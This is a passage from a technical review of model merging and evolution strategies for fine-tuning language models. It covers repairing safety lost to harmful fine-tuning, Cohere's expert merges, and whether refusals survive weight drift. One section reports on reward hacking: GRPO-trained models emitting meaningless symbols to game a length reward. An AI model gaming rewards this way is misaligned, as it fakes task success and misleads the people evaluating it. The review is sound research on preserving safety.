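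Ma and colleagues also compared the 20% of weights most important for safety with the 20% most important for mathematics or code in Llama-3-8B. The two sets overlapped substantially in most layers. The overlap was greater in the attention layers, which move information between words, than in the MLP layers, which process each position separately. Some repairs may still work despite a large overlap, since ReasonAny largely avoided the conflict by keeping only low-sensitivity reasoning changes.

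It is unclear why LED-Merging made the Mistral and WizardLM merges so much safer than either parent. Ma and colleagues credit their choice of weights, but their main tests do not measure over-refusal. Measuring it would help show whether the merged models judge requests better or are just less willing to answer anything.

### Repairs that do too little or too much

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes transplanting blocks of weights from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts. Adding another aligned MLP block sometimes made the model refuse fewer malicious prompts, and a selected subset of blocks could work better than all of them together. Developers who restore only part of a model therefore have to test the particular combination of parts. This applies to SafeMERGE, which, according to *AlignMerge*, restores only the layers whose updates point away from the safety-aligned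 model's, and to *LSSF* (2026), which adds back only a low-rank part of a safety vector.

A repair can also be too weak for the damage. RESTA, a method based on task arithmetic, adds a fixed safety patch to every fine-tuned model:

θ_repaired = θ_finetuned + λ·(θ_aligned − θ_unsafe)

The patch is the same kind of safety vector that Zhao and colleagues used, with θ_unsafe as the deliberately unaligned copy. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it on copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been fine-tuned on harmful data. In a copy trained on 100 examples, the patch raised the share of safe replies from 18% to 99%. In a copy trained on 500 examples from another dataset, the share rose only from 10% to 15%, and in one trained on 1,000 examples from a third, it fell from 11% to 8%. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so the amount of training may not be the only cause of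 the different results. With Qwen3.5-9B, only 10% of replies were safe after patching, even when the model had been trained on just 100 examples.

A larger λ strengthens the repair, but Li and colleagues find that it also increasingly hurts performance on ordinary tasks. A company that fine-tunes models for many customers can't know in advance how strong each repair must be. TRACE therefore simulates the damage by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful and ordinary data. It alternates this with training a small patch to restore refusals without losing task skill. Because the copy gets steadily worse, the patch has to work at many levels of damage.

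With the resulting patch, both Llama and Qwen gave 100% safe replies after all three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. On ordinary tasks, the patched models' accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models'. Li and colleagues train one patch per base model and add it to any customer's version without further adjustment. Unlike the simpler merges, this method requires gradient training at the outset.

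### Command A's six experts

The Canadian company Cohere used merging to combine safety with other skills during development, before any safety training had been lost. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on its 111-billion-parameter model for businesses, describes two rounds of merging. Cohere started from one instruction-following model and fine-tuned six experts from it, one each for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, and answering from retrieved documents, plus a general expert for long texts. It merged these into one model, trained six new experts from the result with preference or reinforcement learning, and merged those as well.

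Cohere trained the safety expert on supervised examples of refusing unsafe requests and on preference pairs that favored helpful answers to legitimate ones. Cohere found preference training crucial for limiting over-refusal but less efficient than supervised training at making the model safer.

Both merges were plain weighted averages, so each expert contributed only a fraction of its task vector, whereas MergeAlign applies each vector in full. Cohere chose the weights by manual search, raising the weight of an expert whose field was underperforming and trying small changes around the best candidate so far. Raising one expert's weight usually improved its field, but the losses in other fields were much harder to predict. SLERP and task vectors did not significantly improve on plain averaging.

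Cohere looked for experts that interfered with the others by making merges that each left out one expert. Some conflicts came from small differences in style or formatting between the experts' training data. Cohere added a little data from other fields to each expert's training, and concluded that consistency between the experts mattered more than getting the best score from each. The added data may explain why averaging lost so little, since no skill depended entirely on one expert's share of the merge.

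On average, scores fell by 1.8% from the expert to the merged model, and most stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's. Code scores fell most. On translating COBOL programs into Python, the code expert scored 64.6% and the finished Command A scored 55.7%. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, they scored 85.4% and 80.2%. The finished model did better than the expert on some other coding tests, including SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 26.8% and the expert 23.4%. These comparisons also include the effects of training after the merge.

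Cohere's safety tables list the finished model, Command A, but not the safety expert, so they do not show how much safety the merges lost. Without a system prompt, Command A gave safe replies to 70.4% of prompts on Cohere's internal test, compared with 80.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 30.2% for Cohere's earlier model, Command R+ Refresh. Command A wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests on the public XSTest benchmark and 7.1% on a harder internal set.

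After merging, Cohere ran a "polishing" phase of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, partly to repair defects from the merge. Cohere reports that this phase had the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully. As in Sakana AI's search, the bottleneck was evaluating the candidates rather than merging them. Cohere used about 500 metrics in developing the final model.

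## Evolution strategies applied to billions of weights

Merging recombines weights that earlier training produced. Evolution strategies (ES) can instead search the weights directly, though few researchers expected this to work on a language model with billions of them. Earlier studies had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. In September 2025, Qiu and colleagues, most of them at the Cognizant AI Lab, reported that a population of 30 noisy copies of the model per round was enough to fine-tune every weight in models with up to eight billion parameters. They revised the paper in February 2026 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. Unlike CMA-ES, their method doesn't learn which weights should change together, so it needs no covariance matrix.

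### One update, worked through

In each round, ES makes N noisy copies of the model, scores them and applies one update:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ R_n·ε_n

- θ is the list of all the model's weights.
- ε_n is the noise for copy n, with one random number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The copy's weights are θ + σ·ε_n, where σ sets how far the copies stray from the original.
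- R_n is the score of copy n, rescaled so that the scores in each round have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The standard formula also divides by σ, but Qiu and colleagues absorb that factor into α.

Suppose one weight is 0.2, with σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and four copies. The scores here are invented.

| Copy | Noise ε | Weight in the copy | Correct answers, % | Rescaled score R | R·ε |
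|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2008 | 57 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.1990 | 51 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2005 | 49 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −1.2 | 0.1988 | 43 | −1.4 | 1.68 |

The last column adds up to 2.5, so its average is 0.625, and the new weight is 0.2 + 0.0005 × 0.625 = 0.2003125. Copy 4 has the largest influence although it scored worst. Its noise lowered the weight, so its bad score pushes the weight up. Every other weight in the model has its own four noise values but uses the same four scores. After the round, the method discards all four copies.

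### Storing seeds instead of noise

Keeping all that noise in memory would be expensive. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, and so does the noise for each copy, which makes 420 GB for 30 copies. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seeds, the starting numbers from which a computer's random number generator can reproduce the same sequence:

1. Set the generator to the copy's seed, produce the noise for one layer at a time and add it to the weights in place.
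2. Run this noisy copy on the training questions and record its score.
3. Reset the generator to the same seed, produce the same noise again and subtract it.
4. After scoring all the copies, go through the seeds once more and add each copy's share of the update, layer by layer.

The computer generates all the noise three times, but it only has to hold the model and one layer's noise in memory. Gradient training needs more memory, partly for the gradients and the optimizer state. ES is also easy to run on many machines, because they only exchange seeds and scores. In principle, the original model and the 15,000 seeds and scores from a run of 500 rounds are enough to rebuild the model at any stage. A developer who discovered that the model had begun refusing less often could use them to find out when the change began.

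### Countdown, mathematics and two puzzles

The main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 problems for 500 rounds, with N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, and tested on 2,000 others.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with three kinds of reinforcement learning. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Dr. GRPO is a variant that doesn't divide by the spread of the group's scores. PPO, an older method, trains an additional model to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. Every method evaluated the same total number of answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with two columns for GRPO because they ran it with two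 software packages, GRPO-Zero (here with groups of 30 answers) and VERL.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (GRPO-Zero) | GRPO (VERL) | Dr. GRPO (VERL) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
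| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies (ES) scored highest for every model. The biggest lead was 16.7 points, for Qwen-2.5-3B. The leads of one or two points for the smallest Qwen and Llama models could be due to chance. ES used the same settings throughout.

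The baselines are less convincing. GRPO's score depends heavily on the implementation, since changing the software raised it from 0.5% to 13.0% on the smallest model and from 14.8% to 27.8% on the next one. According to the appendix, the search for PPO and GRPO-Zero covered four combinations of settings, while VERL ran with standard defaults. VERL produced the best baseline in six of the seven rows, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

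The results for ES and reinforcement learning are closer in mathematics. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems and compared it with three models other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over five benchmarks, the starting model scored 26.5%, and three checkpoints from ES training scored 45.6%, 46.6% and 48.3%. The reinforcement learning models scored 40.8%, 45.1% and 49.6%. Small differences in these averages mean little, because one of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, of which the ES checkpoints solved six, ten and six. Qiu and colleagues' description of ES as competitive here seems right.

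ES also improved models' accuracy on two kinds of puzzle. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and a 3-billion-parameter model went from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku. These results show that ES can teach a model a task it almost always fails, but they don't show that ES does so better than GRPO, because the results table has no reinforcement learning scores for these puzzles.

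### Does ES beat GRPO?

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used Qiu and colleagues' ES code and VERL's version of GRPO to train two small models on 200 examples from each of four tasks. The table gives each method's highest validation accuracy, in per cent.

| Task | Qwen-2.5-1.5B: ES | Qwen-2.5-1.5B: GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B: ES | Llama-3.2-1B: GRPO |
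|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons. Abdi and colleagues say ES stayed within three to four points of GRPO, which is roughly true except for Llama on Countdown, where the gap was 22 points. They suggest the two studies may disagree because they implemented GRPO, chose settings or evaluated the models differently.

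Both studies trained these two models on Countdown, so their results help narrow down the cause. For Llama, ES scored about the same in both, 16.8% and 15.2%, while GRPO with VERL scored 14.9% in one and 37.6% in the other. The disagreement for Llama therefore comes almost entirely from the GRPO runs. For Qwen, both methods scored much higher in the second study, 53.0% versus 37.3% for ES and 56.4% versus 27.8% for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues report each run's peak score, whereas Qiu and colleagues report the score after a fixed amount of training, which probably contributed to the gap.

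In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, a third group (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tried several settings for both methods before comparing them. They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks, again with 200 examples each.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 rounds | ES, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
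| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

ES scored highest on all four tasks after 300 rounds, but after 100 rounds it was 6.8 points behind GRPO on chemistry. Longer ES training also damaged what the model had learned from earlier tasks. Hoy and colleagues chose a GRPO learning rate ten times the one Qiu and colleagues had used with VERL. The models differ, so this isn't proof, but it adds to the suspicion that the original GRPO baselines were too weak.

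Later work from Cognizant's own lab claims a different advantage for ES. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With three correct answers out of ten, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

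On GSM8K, ES and reinforcement learning typically tied with two sampled answers per problem (k = 2), and ES did better for larger k. So reinforcement learning usually did at least as well with a single answer. Hayes and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few successful answers, while ES keeps a wider range of solutions available. If ES also keeps a wider range of replies to harmful requests, a test that samples one reply per request could miss some rare harmful replies.

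Overall, ES can match GRPO on single-answer accuracy, but the evidence doesn't support a general advantage for either method.

### EGGROLL and low-rank noise

Ordinary ES uses graphics cards inefficiently. A card works fastest when it loads a matrix of weights once and multiplies many inputs by it, but every noisy copy of the model has different matrices. Qiu and colleagues address this by using a few copies and having each answer many questions. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that instead changes the noise so that thousands of copies can run together.

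For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, ordinary ES draws m·n random numbers. EGGROLL draws two narrow matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns, and multiplies them:

E = (1/√r) · A·Bᵀ

This takes only (m + n)·r random numbers. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 1, that is 8,192 instead of about 16.8 million. When r = 1, every row of the noise matrix is a multiple of B. For example, if A is the column (1, −2) and B is the row (3, 1), the rows of the product are (3, 1) and (−6, −2).

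The structure saves computation as well as memory. Passing an input u through the noisy layer gives

u·(M + σE)ᵀ = u·Mᵀ + (σ/√r) · (u·B)·Aᵀ

where M is the original weight matrix. The first term uses the same M for every copy, so the card can compute it for all of them in one efficient multiplication. The second term involves only the narrow matrices and adds little work. Sarkar and colleagues report speeds of up to 91% of what the same hardware achieves when it simply runs the model. With large populations, this is more than a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES.

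Each copy's noise has the simple structure, but the final update need not, because it is a weighted sum over all the copies. With r = 1, an update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs at least 4,096 copies to be free of this restriction, and the populations in the experiments were large enough for their models. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that the update approaches that of ordinary ES as r grows, with an error proportional to 1/r. For very large networks, they show that even r = 1 is enough if the noise is small and the score changes smoothly near the current weights.

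In their most unusual experiment, they trained a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit integers, a format that makes backpropagation difficult. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. A Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, reached 3.58 with ordinary gradient descent. The two networks have different architectures and both are tiny by current standards, so the result shows that such training is possible, but not that it is better.

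Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned RWKV-7, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Countdown. On one graphics card, EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at a time, while GRPO could generate only 64. They describe EGGROLL's accuracy as competitive with GRPO's. EGGROLL also did about as well as ordinary ES at training networks from scratch to act in 16 simulated environments.

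### Why 30 copies can be enough

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues against using small populations. In a space with billions of dimensions, two random directions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular, so hardly any of the noise added to each copy of the model points in a useful direction. The paper concludes that ES on all the weights is "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, and proposes searching a much smaller space built from directions already known to reduce the error. The geometry is correct, but the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results of Qiu, Abdi, Hoy and their colleagues.

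Qiu and colleagues suggest that the answer may lie in low intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of values can work as well as adjusting every weight. One can write this as

θ = θ_0 + P·z

where θ_0 is the pre-trained model, z is a short list of numbers to learn, and P is a fixed matrix that spreads them over all the weights. If a short z is enough, many different changes to the full set of weights can solve the same task, and a random search is more likely to come across one. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, add that a small number of steeply curved directions account for most of the improvement.

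Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how common good models are near the pre-trained weights. They define the solution density as the probability that random noise raises the score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this density rose steadily with size. RandOpt, the simplest possible search, makes thousands of noisy copies of a model, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by voting. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES.

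Voting explains much of this result. A single copy did substantially worse than 50 copies voting together, and the models trained by PPO, GRPO and ES all improved when they could also vote over 50 answers. Some of the gain also came from formatting. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 19.0 points from writing correct answers in the expected format and 12.3 points from solving problems it had previously got wrong. GRPO's gains also came partly from formatting. The search failed on a model with 0.1 billion parameters and on models without pre-training.

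Gan and Isola also found that the noise that most improved a copy on one task tended to make it worse at others. Their seven tasks covered mathematics, code, story writing and chemistry but not refusal, so we can't infer from the density of good mathematics models how many of them still refuse harmful requests.

The kind of score also affects how many copies training needs. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that earlier work could train with a single pair of copies because it used a smooth measure of error, while right-or-wrong scoring seemed to need about 30. When most copies get the same questions right, their scores barely differ. Rescaling makes this worse in very small populations. Two copies that score 50.1% and 50.0% receive rescaled scores of 1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 90% and 10%, so a meaningless difference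 produces a full-sized update.

### Better models from worse copies

ES keeps working after good models nearby have become too rare to find, so their existence can't be the whole explanation. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 800 Sudoku or Countdown problems using Qiu and colleagues' settings. At first, many of the noisy copies beat the current model. Partway through training, almost none did, but the model kept improving. The same happened with OLMo 2 7B, another language model, and with a small image classifier.

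A model with three weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its score is

60 + x − 5·(y² + z²)

so that raising x helps, and moving y or z in either direction hurts. The current model has all three weights at zero and scores 60. One copy, at (1, 1, 0), scores 56, and another, at (−1, 0, 1), scores 54. Both are worse than the current model, but the first is better than the second, and their rescaled scores are 1 and −1. The average of the weighted noise is (1, 0.5, −0.5). With α = 0.2, the model moves to (0.2, 0.1, −0.1) and scores 60 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 60.1.

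The copies do badly because their noise is large. Random noise in billions of dimensions has almost exactly the same length every time, so it lowers all their scores by about the same amount, and the differences in score still show which directions are better. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing 300 noise directions at several sizes. Directions that scored relatively well at a large size also tended to do so at a small one.

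Smaller noise produced more copies that beat the current model, but training made less progress. Tiny changes to the weights make the score vary erratically, and small noise doesn't produce differences large enough to stand out from this variation. Updating the model toward only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to the size of a normal update, improved it, but less than the weighted sum did.

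Dailey and colleagues approximate the expected gain from one update as

α·‖g‖² / √(‖g‖² + σ²·tr(Q²)/2 + s²/σ²) − α²·tr(Q)/(2N)

Here g is the slope of the score, Q describes how sharply the score curves downwards in each direction, tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and s is the size of the erratic jumps. The first term is the useful progress, which shrinks if σ is too small, because of the jumps, or too large, because of the curvature. The second term is the progress lost to movement in irrelevant directions. Only this term depends on the population size N, so once N is large enough to make it small, more copies add almost nothing. In the Sudoku run, the gain levelled off at about 30 copies.

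The formula also shows why an update can succeed where every copy fails. Curvature lowers a copy's score by σ²·tr(Q)/2. When α is half of σ and there are 30 copies, it lowers the updated model's score by only 1/120 as much.

Most of the movement is still irrelevant to the task. For a model with d weights and N copies, an update moves at most about α in the useful direction and α·√((d−1)/N) in all the others together. With seven billion weights and 30 copies, that is roughly 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for each useful one. Dailey and colleagues conclude that language models can tolerate very large random changes to their weights. Their evidence is performance on training tasks such as Sudoku and Countdown, which cannot show whether a model's refusals are equally robust to those changes.

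## What evolution strategies change besides the task score

The large random movement that Dailey and colleagues describe could also alter behaviour that the score doesn't measure. Qiu and colleagues found that ES changed a model's outputs less than GRPO did, while Abdi and colleagues found that it made a model forget more. The two groups measured the change in different places, which explains much of the apparent disagreement, but neither measured refusal.

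### Training a model to be brief

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give shorter answers. The reward for a reply y was

R = −|length(y) − length(s)|

where s is the shortest correct answer and length counts characters. They trained on only two prompts, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other asking whether penguins can fly. They tested on eight others, such as naming the capital of France.

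This reward does not depend on whether an answer is right. Any single character gets full marks for the sum, whether it is 8 or a percentage sign, so a model can hack the reward without solving the problem. The usual protection in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model, which discourages outputs the original would hardly ever produce. With β at 0 or 0.01, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with ES never did, even though ES had no such penalty.

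The table shows averages on the test prompts after 1,000 rounds, with standard deviations over up to four runs. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the reward so that 1 is a perfect match in length and 0 is a difference of 2,000 characters.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
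| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

At similar rewards, ES changed the output probabilities much less than GRPO did. Its results also varied less between runs. The paper's figure of 15.5 times, however, compares GRPO's least consistent setting with ES's most consistent one. For the settings with the highest reward, the ratio is about five.

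The averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward, which may be why GRPO without a penalty appears to have diverged less than GRPO with one. The finding that ES never hacked the reward rests on only 12 runs, four at each of three noise levels. If ES hacked this reward in a fifth of all runs, 12 runs would still all be clean about 7% of the time. Qiu and colleagues also used KL divergence as a stand-in for preserved ability and did not report how many of the short answers were correct.

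### Why averaging over noise might prevent hacking

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations, the simpler being that GRPO and ES add randomness in different places. GRPO samples every word fragment at random, so a long reply has hundreds of chances to include an odd symbol that happens to raise the reward. Training then makes that symbol more likely. In ES, each noisy copy of the model gives its most probable answer, so such a symbol can be rewarded only once it is part of some copy's most probable answer.

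Their other explanation is that ES improves the average score of a cloud of models around the current one,

J(θ) = E[ R(θ + σ·ε) ]

where E is the average over the noise ε. Suppose a hacked model scores 1.0, but only 20% of its noisy copies keep the trick and the rest score 0.5. Its average is 0.60. An honest model scores 0.9, 95% of its copies keep that score and the rest get 0.5, for an average of 0.88. ES favours the honest model although the hacked one has the higher score at the centre.

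The argument assumes that adding noise to the weights usually breaks a hack. If 95% of the noisy copies kept the hack, the hacked model would average 0.975 and ES would favour it. Qiu and colleagues say only that a hacked solution "usually" lacks good neighbours, and they note that there is still no direct evidence for their broader explanation that ES smooths out a jagged reward.

The paper's impact statement goes further, claiming that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the base model's "ethical guardrails". The paper doesn't test this, and it doesn't follow from the conciseness experiment, because a model can lose its refusals without hacking its reward. Averaging a task score over noisy copies gives us no reason to expect the fine-tuned model to keep refusals that the score doesn't measure. The claim matters because the statement also recommends ES to non-experts for customizing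 models, and they are probably the least likely to test for lost guardrails.

### Forgetting that continues after the task is learned

To check whether training harmed performance on other tasks, Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown and tested its checkpoints on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 rounds. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended roughly 10% below its best value, whereas with GRPO it stayed stable.

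The two methods differed even more in their effect on the weights. After 500 rounds, the ES model's weights were about 1,000 times as far from the original as the GRPO model's. GRPO left around 95% of the weights almost unchanged, moving them by less than 0.000001, whereas ES moved nearly all of them. Abdi and colleagues argue that these large, dense changes cause the forgetting. Their evidence is that the weight changes and the forgetting grew together in one model, tested on one benchmark.

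Hoy and colleagues extended the comparison to a sequence of tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, then on mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, with 100 ES rounds for each. Accuracy on MMLU, which neither method trained on, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the order reversed, as ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. So ES does not damage everything it leaves unscored. (The IFEval gain says little about safety, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully could follow harmful ones too.)

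Training with ES on a sequence of tasks also reduced accuracy on earlier tasks. In three runs with ES, average Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after training on that task to 64.9% at the end of the sequence, although the final figure varied widely between runs. With GRPO, it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and again did not fall with GRPO.

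### How far uninformative scores move the weights

A short calculation explains most of the distance. Suppose the scores carry no information at all, so that a copy's rescaled score R_n has nothing to do with its noise. In one round, a single weight changes by

(α/N) · Σ R_n·ε_n

Each ε_n has a variance of 1. Rescaling gives the scores a standard deviation of 1, so their squares add up to N. The variance of the change is therefore (α²/N²)·N = α²/N. Each round draws fresh noise, so the variances add up, and after T rounds the root-mean-square change in each weight is

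α·√(T/N)

With α = 0.0005, T = 500 and N = 30, this comes to 0.0005 × √16.7, or about 0.002. Even if the model learned nothing, ES would move a typical weight about as far as the most altered weights moved in the ordinary fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues measured.

For a model with d weights, the total distance from the starting point is α·√(T·d/N). Hoy and colleagues derived the same formula and tested it. In their sequence, α was 0.00075, N was 30, and d was about four billion.

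| ES rounds so far | Distance from the formula | Measured distance, ES | Measured distance, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula predicts how far the weights move to within 1%, without using any information about the tasks. Almost all of the movement is a random walk, and the part that improves performance on Countdown or chemistry is too small to noticeably affect the total distance. The formula fit Llama nearly as well.

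Hoy and colleagues found that ES moved 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO, about a tenth of the 1,000-fold ratio that Abdi and colleagues reported. If Abdi and colleagues kept the original ES settings, the formula gives an ES distance of about 80 for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, close to the distance of 87 that Hoy and colleagues measured after one task. The ratios would then differ mainly because GRPO moved much less in the earlier study.

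The random walk continues after the model has learned the task, because rescaling turns even chance differences in the copies' scores into full-sized updates. This fits the HellaSwag curve, which kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. GRPO, by contrast, slows down because a question contributes no update once all the sampled answers to it are correct.

A developer can shorten the random walk by stopping early, and Hoy and colleagues found that 100 rounds per task avoided the sharp losses they saw with 300. Using more copies also shortens it, but halving the distance takes four times as many. Hoy and colleagues did not try averaging the final weights of four runs with different seeds, but this should have a similar effect, because the random parts would partly cancel while the useful part would remain if it is similar across runs.

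### Low KL divergence despite a large drift

A model can move far in weight space while its answers to some prompts barely change. As in the estimate of DARE's damage, the KL divergence after small weight changes δ is roughly ½ · Σ F_i·δ_i², where F depends on the prompts. Suppose weight space has only two directions, with F = 0.02 for the first and F = 0 for the second. A model that moves 5 along the first direction has a KL divergence of 0.25. A model that moves 1 along the first and 100 along the second travels about 20 times as far in total, but its KL divergence is 0.01.

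But if the second direction has F = 0.0001 for harmful requests, the second model's KL divergence on those requests is at least 0.5. KL divergence can therefore be small on the training task and large on other inputs.

ES makes this more likely, because the score corrects some of the random movement and leaves the rest alone. In the approximation that Hoy and colleagues use, a direction that matters to the task has some curvature q, and each round does two things to the model's displacement along it. It multiplies the displacement by

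h = 1 − α·σ·q/σ_R

where σ_R is the spread of the unscaled scores, and then adds fresh noise with variance α²/N. If h is 0.98, each round removes 2% of the displacement, and the variance levels off at about 25 times that of a single round. Along a direction that doesn't matter to the task, q is 0 and h is 1. Nothing pulls the model back, and after 500 rounds the variance is 500 times that of a single round.

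The task score doesn't correct changes along a direction that affects refusal but not Countdown. The more separate refusal is from the task, the less optimizing the score does to preserve it. This is the opposite of the intuition from merging, where problems arose because safety and the task relied on the same weights.

The measurements on Qwen3-4B show the expected pattern. After training on Countdown alone, the KL divergence on Countdown was 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, which agrees with the result from Qiu and colleagues. But ES had a divergence of 0.13 on both chemistry and reading comprehension, while GRPO had 0.04 on chemistry and 0.05 on reading comprehension. Later in the sequence, training on mathematics shifted the chemistry answers by a median of 0.31 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO.

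These figures come from three runs that differed a lot. The ratio of the average shift on the other tasks to the shift on the trained task is 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, but the ES ratio has a standard deviation of 0.41. In the only run with Llama, GRPO shifted chemistry and reading comprehension more than ES did after Countdown training. The evidence that ES changes spread more widely is strong for the weights but only moderate for the outputs.

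In the conciseness experiment, Qiu and colleagues measured KL divergence on eight everyday questions similar to the two they had trained on. Their measurement therefore can't show how training affected replies to harmful requests or to questions about code or chemistry.

### How much random noise refusal can withstand

If most of the ES movement is random, it helps to know what random noise of the same size does to refusal. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested the effect of noise on chat models in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025). They added normally distributed noise to all the weights of several models and measured performance on general knowledge, mathematics, code and AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant up to some noise level and then collapsed. They call the stable region a basin, and larger models generally had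 wider basins.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score was perfect up to a noise level of 0.001 per weight, and mathematics and general knowledge scores were unchanged up to 0.0015. Under a looser definition of the basin, which requires only that the model average at least 90% on safety, it extended to 0.003. The coding score fell from 88% without noise to 80% at 0.003, 54% at 0.0045 and zero at 0.006. The paper also claims with 99% confidence that scores are unchanged in over 90% of directions at 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

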